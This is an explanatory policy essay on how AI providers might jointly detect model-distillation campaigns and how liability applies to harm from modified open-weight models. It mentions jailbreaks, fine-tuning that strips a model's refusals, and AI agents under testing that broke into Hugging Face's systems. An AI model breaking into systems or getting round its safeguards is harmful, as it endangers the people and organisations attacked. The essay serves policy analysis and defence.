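To add up the requests, the providers must first recognise that ten accounts belong to one person. Email addresses help little because anyone can create more. Phone numbers and payment cards are harder to replace in bulk, but a reseller with 20,000 accounts can evidently do it. Adding up single accounts wouldn't have exposed OpenAI's July campaign either. Each user sent four prompts, so even ten providers would have counted only 40 per user. Each provider therefore has to group related accounts before the providers compare what the groups have in common, such as a payment method.

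### Adding up without pooling the logs

The simplest way to compare users is to match protected identifiers. Every provider puts its users' phone numbers through the same public function and sends the resulting codes to a coordinator, with a count of suspicious requests for each. The same number always gives the same code, so the coordinator can add up each user's counts across providers. But the coordinator could also recover the phone numbers by guessing, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer that tries ten million a second gets through them all in 17 minutes. To prevent this, the providers can mix in a shared secret key that the coordinator doesn't have. The random number that protects a commitment from guessing wouldn't work, because two providers would then get different codes for the same person. Even with the key, the coordinator learns which codes appear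 at which companies, and any provider that obtained the coordinator's list could use the key to test guesses.

Private set intersection lets two providers find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose provider A's list contains the identifiers 5 and 8, and B's contains 5 and 9:

1. A picks a secret power, 3, and sends B the results 5³ = 125 and 8³ = 512.
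2. B picks the secret power 2, squares what it received and returns 15,625 and 262,144.
3. B also squares its own identifiers and sends A the results, 25 and 81.
4. A cubes those and gets 15,625 and 531,441.
5. The value 15,625 appears in both sets, so A knows that 5 is on both lists.

Real systems use arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from 125 to 5. A learns the matches and the length of B's list, but nothing about B's other users. The basic method doesn't give a total. If each provider listed everyone with more than 50 suspicious requests, repeated comparisons would show that one person was on all ten lists, but a provider would also learn which of its listed users were on a competitor's list.

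Secure aggregation reveals a total without revealing the numbers that went into it. Suppose three providers have each counted 60 requests from one user. A and B privately agree on a random number, 37, which A adds to its count and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 85, and B and C with 12. The coordinator receives 60 + 37 + 85 = 182 from A, 60 − 37 + 12 = 35 from B, and 60 − 85 − 12 = −37 from C. None of these figures alone reveals a provider's count, but they add up to the true total, 180. With ten providers each counting 60, the total would be 600. The providers still need a common code for the user, so a working system would have to combine secure aggregation with protected identifiers.

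| Technique | What it reveals about misuse | What else it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Protected identifiers | Each user's total | To the coordinator, which providers each coded user has used, and how much |
| Private set intersection | Which users are on both lists | To one or both providers, that these users are on the other's list |
| Secure aggregation | The total for each code | Nothing about separate providers, unless all but one pool what they know |

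All three techniques work in other fields. Advertisers match coded email addresses with websites, for example, and Google has used secure aggregation to improve its phone keyboard. As far as is publicly known, they are only proposals for detecting misuse across AI providers. AI companies now use a simpler method. Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, which lets a recipient search its own logs for the same signs. This helps once somebody has noticed a campaign, but not when the activity stays below every provider's limit and nobody has anything to report.

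### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The six companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

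- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or hacking.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for requests about biology and hacking that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes.

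The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the only nine purposes for which a company may use the information it receives. All are related to safety or security, such as improving its detection systems or testing its models. The paper calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. But neither paper gives the number of alerts, banned accounts or campaigns detected, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieved.

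The exchange has covered copying since at least April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect it. OpenAI also shared information about the July campaign with the Forum and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness. Such a warning is probably the most useful thing a victim can share, because other companies can fix the flaw even if they never identify the attackers.

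The advisory lists xAI's Grok among the targets, but xAI isn't one of the six members, and neither are the smaller companies that resell access to many models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The three agencies want companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, which would require a much wider group.

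### What cloud companies know about their customers

Cloud companies hold two kinds of information that a model developer may lack. Some resell access to models, so they can see traffic that doesn't go through the developer's own service. Anthropic found that the account networks split their traffic between its service and other companies' clouds. Cloud companies also rent out chips, so they know who is paying for large amounts of computing.

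According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that US export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and confirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies narrows that exemption. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

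Operators therefore have to find out who owns their customers, which is harder than recording a name and a payment card, because a shell company can hide its parent.

The rule partly anticipates divided activity, because it adds up computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system. But it doesn't add up computing across unrelated operators. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, it would have 7,000, but each company would see only 700, which is below the limit of about 750. The techniques that apply to the example of the 600 requests could in principle reveal the total here too, and more easily, because far fewer customers rent 700 chips than use a chatbot.

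### A government fusion centre

Providers can only share what they have seen themselves, while intelligence agencies may know who is trying to obtain a dangerous ability and why. In July 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed combining what the two know in an AI threat fusion centre, an office where government agencies and outside partners share information about threats.

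Hersman's case is strongest for biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials already have ways of exchanging information about them. Attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and no such channels exist. A provider may therefore not recognise a worrying series of questions. Hersman also points to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, when the government and the company had no shared set of facts and improvised the procedure. Several think tanks have made related proposals, including one from IAPS for a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

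The shutdown also gives companies reason to be wary. The Forum's May paper warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will expose them to penalties, and a company that reported a weakness in its own safeguards to a fusion centre might get another letter ordering it to stop. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low and sees better channels as the way to rebuild it. For that to work, the government would probably have to promise not to use voluntary reports against the companies that made them, except in an emergency. The centre would also be more centralised than the Forum, and customers would have good reason to ask whether officials could search records about them. It would need far less data about users if it mostly sent warnings to companies instead of collecting reports from them.

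### When the alarm is wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when violators are rare. Suppose several providers have 500 million users between them, of whom 24,000 are copying a model. A detector that catches all 24,000 and wrongly flags only one honest user in 10,000 will also flag about 50,000 innocent people, roughly two thirds of everyone it flags. Neither Anthropic's February report nor the Forum's papers give a false-alarm rate.

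Some honest users behave much like the accounts in a distillation campaign. Students at one university may share a network and send hundreds of versions of the same homework question. A start-up testing its product may send thousands of repetitive requests from new accounts. Companies often act against whole groups of accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands or tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week and removes entire networks. Anthropic found that resellers mix unrelated requests with the distillation requests, which suggests that such networks include people who weren't copying anything.

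A user who is banned by mistake at least knows about it and can appeal. The three agencies also recommend that companies subtly change their answers to suspected copiers, to make the data less useful for training. An innocent researcher who got such answers might never find out, and could publish results based on them. If companies do this at all, they should require much stronger evidence than for a warning or an identity check.

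If providers act on each other's alarms, one provider's mistake can lock an honest user out of all of them. Suppose each of six providers wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. If one alarm is enough for all six to ban someone, about 0.6% of honest users lose access everywhere. If two providers must reach the same conclusion independently, the figure falls to about 0.0015%. As with the holders of a divided key, this protection requires the providers' errors to be independent. Two companies that use the same list of suspicious network addresses will make the same mistakes.

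Privacy is at risk even if providers never exchange the text of conversations. Anthropic identified individual researchers from data about their requests, and it could do the same with a journalist or a dissident. The privacy techniques limit what providers learn about each other's customers, but not what each provider learns about its own. They also don't define what counts as suspicious.

### Competitors who decide together

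Rivals who agree to refuse the same customers invite scrutiny under competition law, because they could use such an agreement to keep out a new competitor. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance. The narrow categories and permitted uses help, as does letting each company decide how to respond to a warning. A blacklist that every member had to follow would be much harder to defend.

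Copying is a difficult case because the companies whose models are copied have both safety and commercial reasons to stop it. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon concerns everyone, but a start-up that trains a cheap customer-service model on Claude's answers mainly threatens Anthropic's sales. If the companies treated both as security threats, they could use safety information to protect their market. It would be sensible to share information about copying only when it involves large-scale fraud or clearly dangerous abilities, and to let an outside auditor check a sample of the cases.

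Shared monitoring concentrates less power than a single custodian does, as long as providers act separately. Each sets its own rules, keeps its own logs and controls only its own service, and a user banned by one company can go to another. But violators can switch providers too, and the more effectively the companies prevent this, the closer they come to deciding jointly who may use the best AI models.

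These companies may soon write common rules as well. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three plan to start a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says they have modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can bar people from the industry, but a government agency supervises it and hears appeals. The reported plan is for the new body to set standards, not to decide which users to ban. If it ever did decide bans, users would need a comparable right to appeal to somebody outside the companies.

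### What monitoring can't see

So far monitoring has made copying more expensive without stopping it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, and OpenAI linked people working for Moonshot to another campaign in July, so exposure apparently didn't deter the company. The penalty was mostly the loss of some accounts, which is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

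Providers also have little time to detect a campaign. The advisory says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the shutdown then made it unavailable for more than two weeks, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the advisory is right, Moonshot had at most about four weeks of access before the launch, so a monthly comparison of totals could easily have come too late.

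Some copying involves no suspicious account. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) points out that a developer can buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which is much harder to detect than a direct campaign. The sellers may have used the service normally.

Once a developer publishes the weights of a copied model, people can run it privately, and no provider logs their requests. Better methods of combining providers' logs can't reveal this use, so shared monitoring can protect only the models that companies still keep behind a service.

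## Liability for harm done with a modified model

No provider logs what people do with a downloaded model, but a victim can still sue the companies that supplied it.

Suppose an American developer publishes a model's weights for free. A German software firm fine-tunes the model into an assistant for security testers, removing most of its refusals in the process, and sells it as a program that runs on the customer's machine. One customer uses it to break into a hospital's network and the home computers of its staff, and a patient dies during the disruption. The police may never find the attacker, who probably couldn't pay damages, so the patient's family will seek compensation from the firm and the developer.

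### Is a model a product?

The main European law for such a claim is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026. The family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

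The directive expressly covers software. Under its explanatory recitals, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. The German firm's assistant clearly qualifies. The weights alone are a harder case, because the recitals exclude information, such as an e-book or source code. A weights file does nothing until another program runs it, so the developer could argue that it published only information. A court would more likely treat the weights as a component of the assistant, since components can be intangible.

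The developer's best defence is an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as marketing it, but giving it away in the course of business does. The exemption would probably cover a university that publishes a model for research but not a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid service, though courts have yet to decide. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use and modify. Many open-weight developers keep their training code private or restrict use in their licences, so their models may not fit that description.

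If the developer is exempt, the family can still sue the German firm, which is responsible for any free component it builds into a commercial product.

### Who answers for the modification?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Removing a model's refusals surely increases a hazard, but a careful developer will have foreseen it, so the first condition may not be met.

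A threshold from other EU rules could have the same effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act place a developer's duties only on people who modify a model significantly, and that removing safeguards takes too little computation to count as significant.

The German firm can't escape liability this way, because a company that puts its own name on a product also counts as its manufacturer. The directive applies only to commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the result for free.

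If the American developer isn't exempt, it can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist at release. It would argue that its model refused to help attackers until the German firm changed it. The family would reply that the model was defective from the start, because a few minutes of fine-tuning could remove its safeguards. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but this one is well known, so the developer couldn't easily plead that nobody knows how to make safeguards last. A court might still decide that the public isn't entitled to expect safeguards that no developer can build.

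The attacker's crime wouldn't reduce either company's liability. A manufacturer of a defective product stays fully liable when a third party contributes to the damage, for instance by exploiting a security flaw. But the family must first prove the defect, and a model that does what its user asks may not be defective, just as a kitchen knife isn't defective merely because someone can use it as a weapon.

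The rules are stricter for companies that keep control of their software, which stay liable for defects that arise after release, including those caused by a missing security update. A developer that has published weights can issue a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and the recitals excuse a manufacturer in that position. Open release may therefore reduce a developer's liability while also ending its power to withdraw the model.

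### Which losses count?

Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of damage. The table applies the rules to the attack on the hospital:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The patient's death | Yes |
| A nurse's depression after the attack | Yes, if doctors recognise it as an illness |
| The nurse's ruined computer, which she also used for work | Yes |
| Her erased family photographs | Yes, for the cost of recovering them |
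| Work files on the same computer | No |
| The hospital's repairs and lost income | No |
| Patients' records that the attacker published | No, because a loss of privacy isn't enough by itself |

Companies and public bodies bear most of the financial losses from cyberattacks, and they can't claim compensation under the directive. They can still sue under other national laws, but usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. For victims who qualify under the directive, neither a contract nor national law may cap the compensation.

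### Proving what happened

The companies hold evidence that the family needs. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose what it has. If the defendant fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and needn't explain how the AI system works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

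This works well against a company that runs a model as a service and logs requests. In the example, the assistant ran on the attacker's own machine, so neither company has a record of the attack. The disclosure rules also don't cover third parties, such as an internet provider, so the family may struggle to prove that the attacker used this assistant. Signed attestation reports could help only if the attacker's machine had produced them.

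### How far Europe has got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed a law that takes effect on time (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a notice from its parliament (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill, according to the blogger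 Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The delays matter because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so victims in a country that is late have to rely on older national rules. National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith notes that Finland won't let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finland and Sweden propose making it easier to presume a defect.

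Models already on the market, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (released in 2025), stay under the old rules. A company that substantially modifies one of them and sells the result after the deadline is marketing a new product.

A second law, the AI liability directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault, including for companies and for kinds of harm that the product rules leave out. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

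The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened the case for new rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to harm that AI agents cause during testing, before any product is on sale. Hugging Face probably couldn't have used the product liability directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and the models that broke into its systems were still being tested. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants liability to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

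### Suing a developer in the United States

American victims have no comparable single law and mostly rely on state law. In a negligence claim, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In many states, victims who claim that a product was badly designed must show that a safer design was reasonably available.

The most important early ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component. By the same reasoning, a victim could sue the developer of a model that another company built into its product. But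 the ruling only let the case continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

A criminal user is a bigger obstacle to a claim in American courts than under the EU directive. Judges often treat somebody else's crime as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal link between a company's conduct and the harm. They make an exception when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable for what an intruder does. The hospital patient's family would argue that publishing a model good at hacking is dangerous because criminals will use it. The developer would answer that the attacker could have used another open model, so its release made no difference. That defense becomes more convincing as developers publish more comparable models.

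Holding the developer liable as an accomplice would be harder still. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law, but the Court held that this was not enough to make a plausible case that they had helped gun traffickers. A federal statute shields gun makers, but not AI developers, from most suits. The Court's view of what counts as helping a crime could still protect AI developers.

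Lawmakers have proposed to move the law in both directions:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A company that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer.
- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about them.
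- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system acted autonomously.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, impose safety duties on large developers. The states enforce them with fines, and neither law gives victims a new right to sue.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Developers would then not be held responsible, at least under state law, when users commit crimes with their models.

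### When the firm can't pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages that a court would award. Winning a lawsuit against such a firm achieves little, and Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability also deters such firms less.

Suppose the German firm has $50 million, and its assistant could cause $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $1 million would cut the chance of this by one percentage point, saving society 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million on average. But the firm can't lose more than its $50 million, so the precaution saves it only 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million on average. That is less than the $1 million cost, so the firm skips the precaution. Only a firm with more than $100 million to lose would gain by paying for it.

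Raising the damages to $20 billion would change nothing, because the firm already couldn't pay $10 billion. Its inability to pay also affects whether it sells the assistant. With a 3% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $300 million, but the firm expects to pay only $1.5 million. If it makes $2 million in profit from the assistant, it gains by selling it, although society loses heavily.

Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better than strict liability (liability without fault) in this situation. Suppose the precaution would reduce the risk from 3% to 2%, and a court would consider it part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves the firm only $0.5 million. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it avoids the full $1.5 million in expected liability and has reason to spend the $1 million.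 This advantage disappears if victims can't prove which precaution the firm skipped, or if nobody can trace the attack to the firm's product.

Whether a firm can pay damages depends as much on the size of the harm as on the size of the firm. A large AI company could pay for the $10 billion cyberattack, but no AI company could pay for a pandemic.

### What Character.AI's creditors can recover

Even a well-known company with millions of users can run out of money. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, faced several lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle a number of them on undisclosed terms.

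On 12 October Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection, an American bankruptcy procedure that halts most lawsuits against a company while it reorganises or sells its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs and planned an auction starting with a $20 million bid from Disney. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it wanted to sell all or nearly all of its assets. In early December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

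People with unpaid injury claims generally rank as unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose those lenders and costs take $8 million of the $32 million sale price, the company owes $50 million in other unsecured debts, and courts value the injury claims at $70 million. The remaining $24 million would be split across $120 million in claims, so each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. The figures other than the sale price are hypothetical, and the total value of any outstanding injury claims isn't public.

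Victims of a bankrupt company may recover more if it had liability insurance or if someone else shares the blame. Bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a suit against another defendant, and one like Google could pay any likely award. For the same reason, the hospital patient's family would want to sue the American developer as well as the small German firm.

A bankrupt company's users also have an interest in what it sells. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in October, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* adds that they wanted these concerns resolved before the company could sell its data. Such limits protect the people in the chats, but may lower the sale price and leave less for creditors, including bereaved families.

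The EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up schemes to compensate victims when defendants are insolvent. The European Union recommends that these schemes not use public money. A levy on AI companies could fund one, but the levy would give a company a reason to be more careful only if it rose with that company's own risk.

### Compulsory insurance

Before a firm sells or releases a powerful model, a government could require it to carry enough insurance to cover the harm the model could cause. If the German firm had to insure the full $10 billion and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the $1 million precaution would cut its premium by about $100 million, so the firm would take the precaution. In Shavell's model, the insurance has to be compulsory because a firm with $50 million has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay.

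The United States already does something similar for nuclear power. Under a 1957 law, operators carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a shared fund, for a total of about $16 billion. In exchange, the law caps their liability.

Insurers know far less about AI disasters than about reactor accidents, because they have few past AI losses to learn from. In late 2025, several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. If no insurer offers the required cover, the requirement becomes a ban on release. Insurance can also make a firm less careful unless the insurer inspects its work or charges more for risky behaviour. A few insurers would then effectively decide who may release a model and on what terms, with less public oversight than a regulator would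 have. A developer abroad could still publish weights without insurance.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, as another remedy. Courts can't collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts, but they can impose punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running such a risk.

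Suppose a developer with $5 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The developer could pay only half of that, so the uncollectable part of the expected harm is 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million. If the model also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first, a court would have to add $50 million ÷ 0.5 = $100 million to the damages for that accident to make up for the uncollectable part. The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk and would have good reason to reduce it.

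For the German firm, the same calculation gives about $199 million, four times what it owns. Weil's proposal therefore works for companies that can pay a large sum but not an enormous one. Small firms would still need insurance, which Weil also supports.

American courts couldn't simply adopt this method. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards should reach ten times the victim's actual loss. Punitive damages of $100 million for a $1 million accident would be a hundred times the loss. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand. Companies would have more reason to hide near misses, so the scheme would need strong protection for employees who report them. The scheme also gives companies no incentive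 to prevent a disaster that is unlikely to be preceded by a smaller accident.

### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Sites that host models and companies that rent out chips are easier to find than an anonymous modifier, and many can afford to pay damages. A law could require them to remove models that a regulator has found dangerous, check who their large customers are, and pay damages if they ignored clear warnings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists, among possible legal tools, liability for hosts and for computing companies that don't check their customers.

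The EU directive does little of this. An online marketplace can be liable like a distributor, but only if it appears to be or control the supplier and doesn't identify a responsible company in time. A site where strangers post free models doesn't fit that description well.

General liability for everything users upload would make hosts too cautious. If a host earns $10 from a model and faces an expected $1,000 in damages, it will remove the model even if the public gains a million dollars from it. Hosts would probably be quick to remove research on how safeguards fail. A narrow duty to act on specific warnings avoids most of this overcaution. It would make dangerous models harder for casual users to find, though existing copies would still work.

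### Would strict liability end open release?

Strict liability for every harm that anyone causes with a published model would probably end most open releases by established companies. A company that sells access can cut off dangerous customers and raise its prices to cover damages, but a developer that gives its weights away can do neither. If a release would bring the public $200 million in benefits and $20 million in harm, but earn the developer only $5 million indirectly, a developer that has to pay for the harm won't publish, and the public will lose a net benefit of $180 million.

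The developers that continued to release open models would be those least affected by lawsuits, such as hobbyists, firms with few assets and companies beyond the reach of the courts. A large company could also release models through a subsidiary with little money. The remaining open models might then be tested less than today's.

Strict liability would also favour large model sellers over small ones, because large companies can survive a year of heavy losses and spread the cost of lawyers and insurance over many customers. Requiring every seller to carry insurance would force small firms to account for the harm they might cause, but would drive some out of business. It is reasonable to accept those closures when the firms sell assistants that could shut down a hospital, but not when they sell programs that sort a shop's invoices, so insurance requirements should depend on what a model can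 do.

The EU directive is much milder than strict liability for every harm, because it requires a defect and exempts non-commercial releases. Its approach makes most sense for a company like the German firm, which chose to remove the refusals and earns money from each customer. Negligence seems the better rule for the original developer. A developer would have a good defence if it had tested the model before release, filtered dangerous material from its training data and considered what comparable models could already do, but not if it had ignored alarming test results.

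Neither rule would deter the attacker, who already faces prison. Liability affects the companies that supply the tools, and it doesn't give anyone control over other people's computers. Judges decide one case at a time, in public and subject to appeal.
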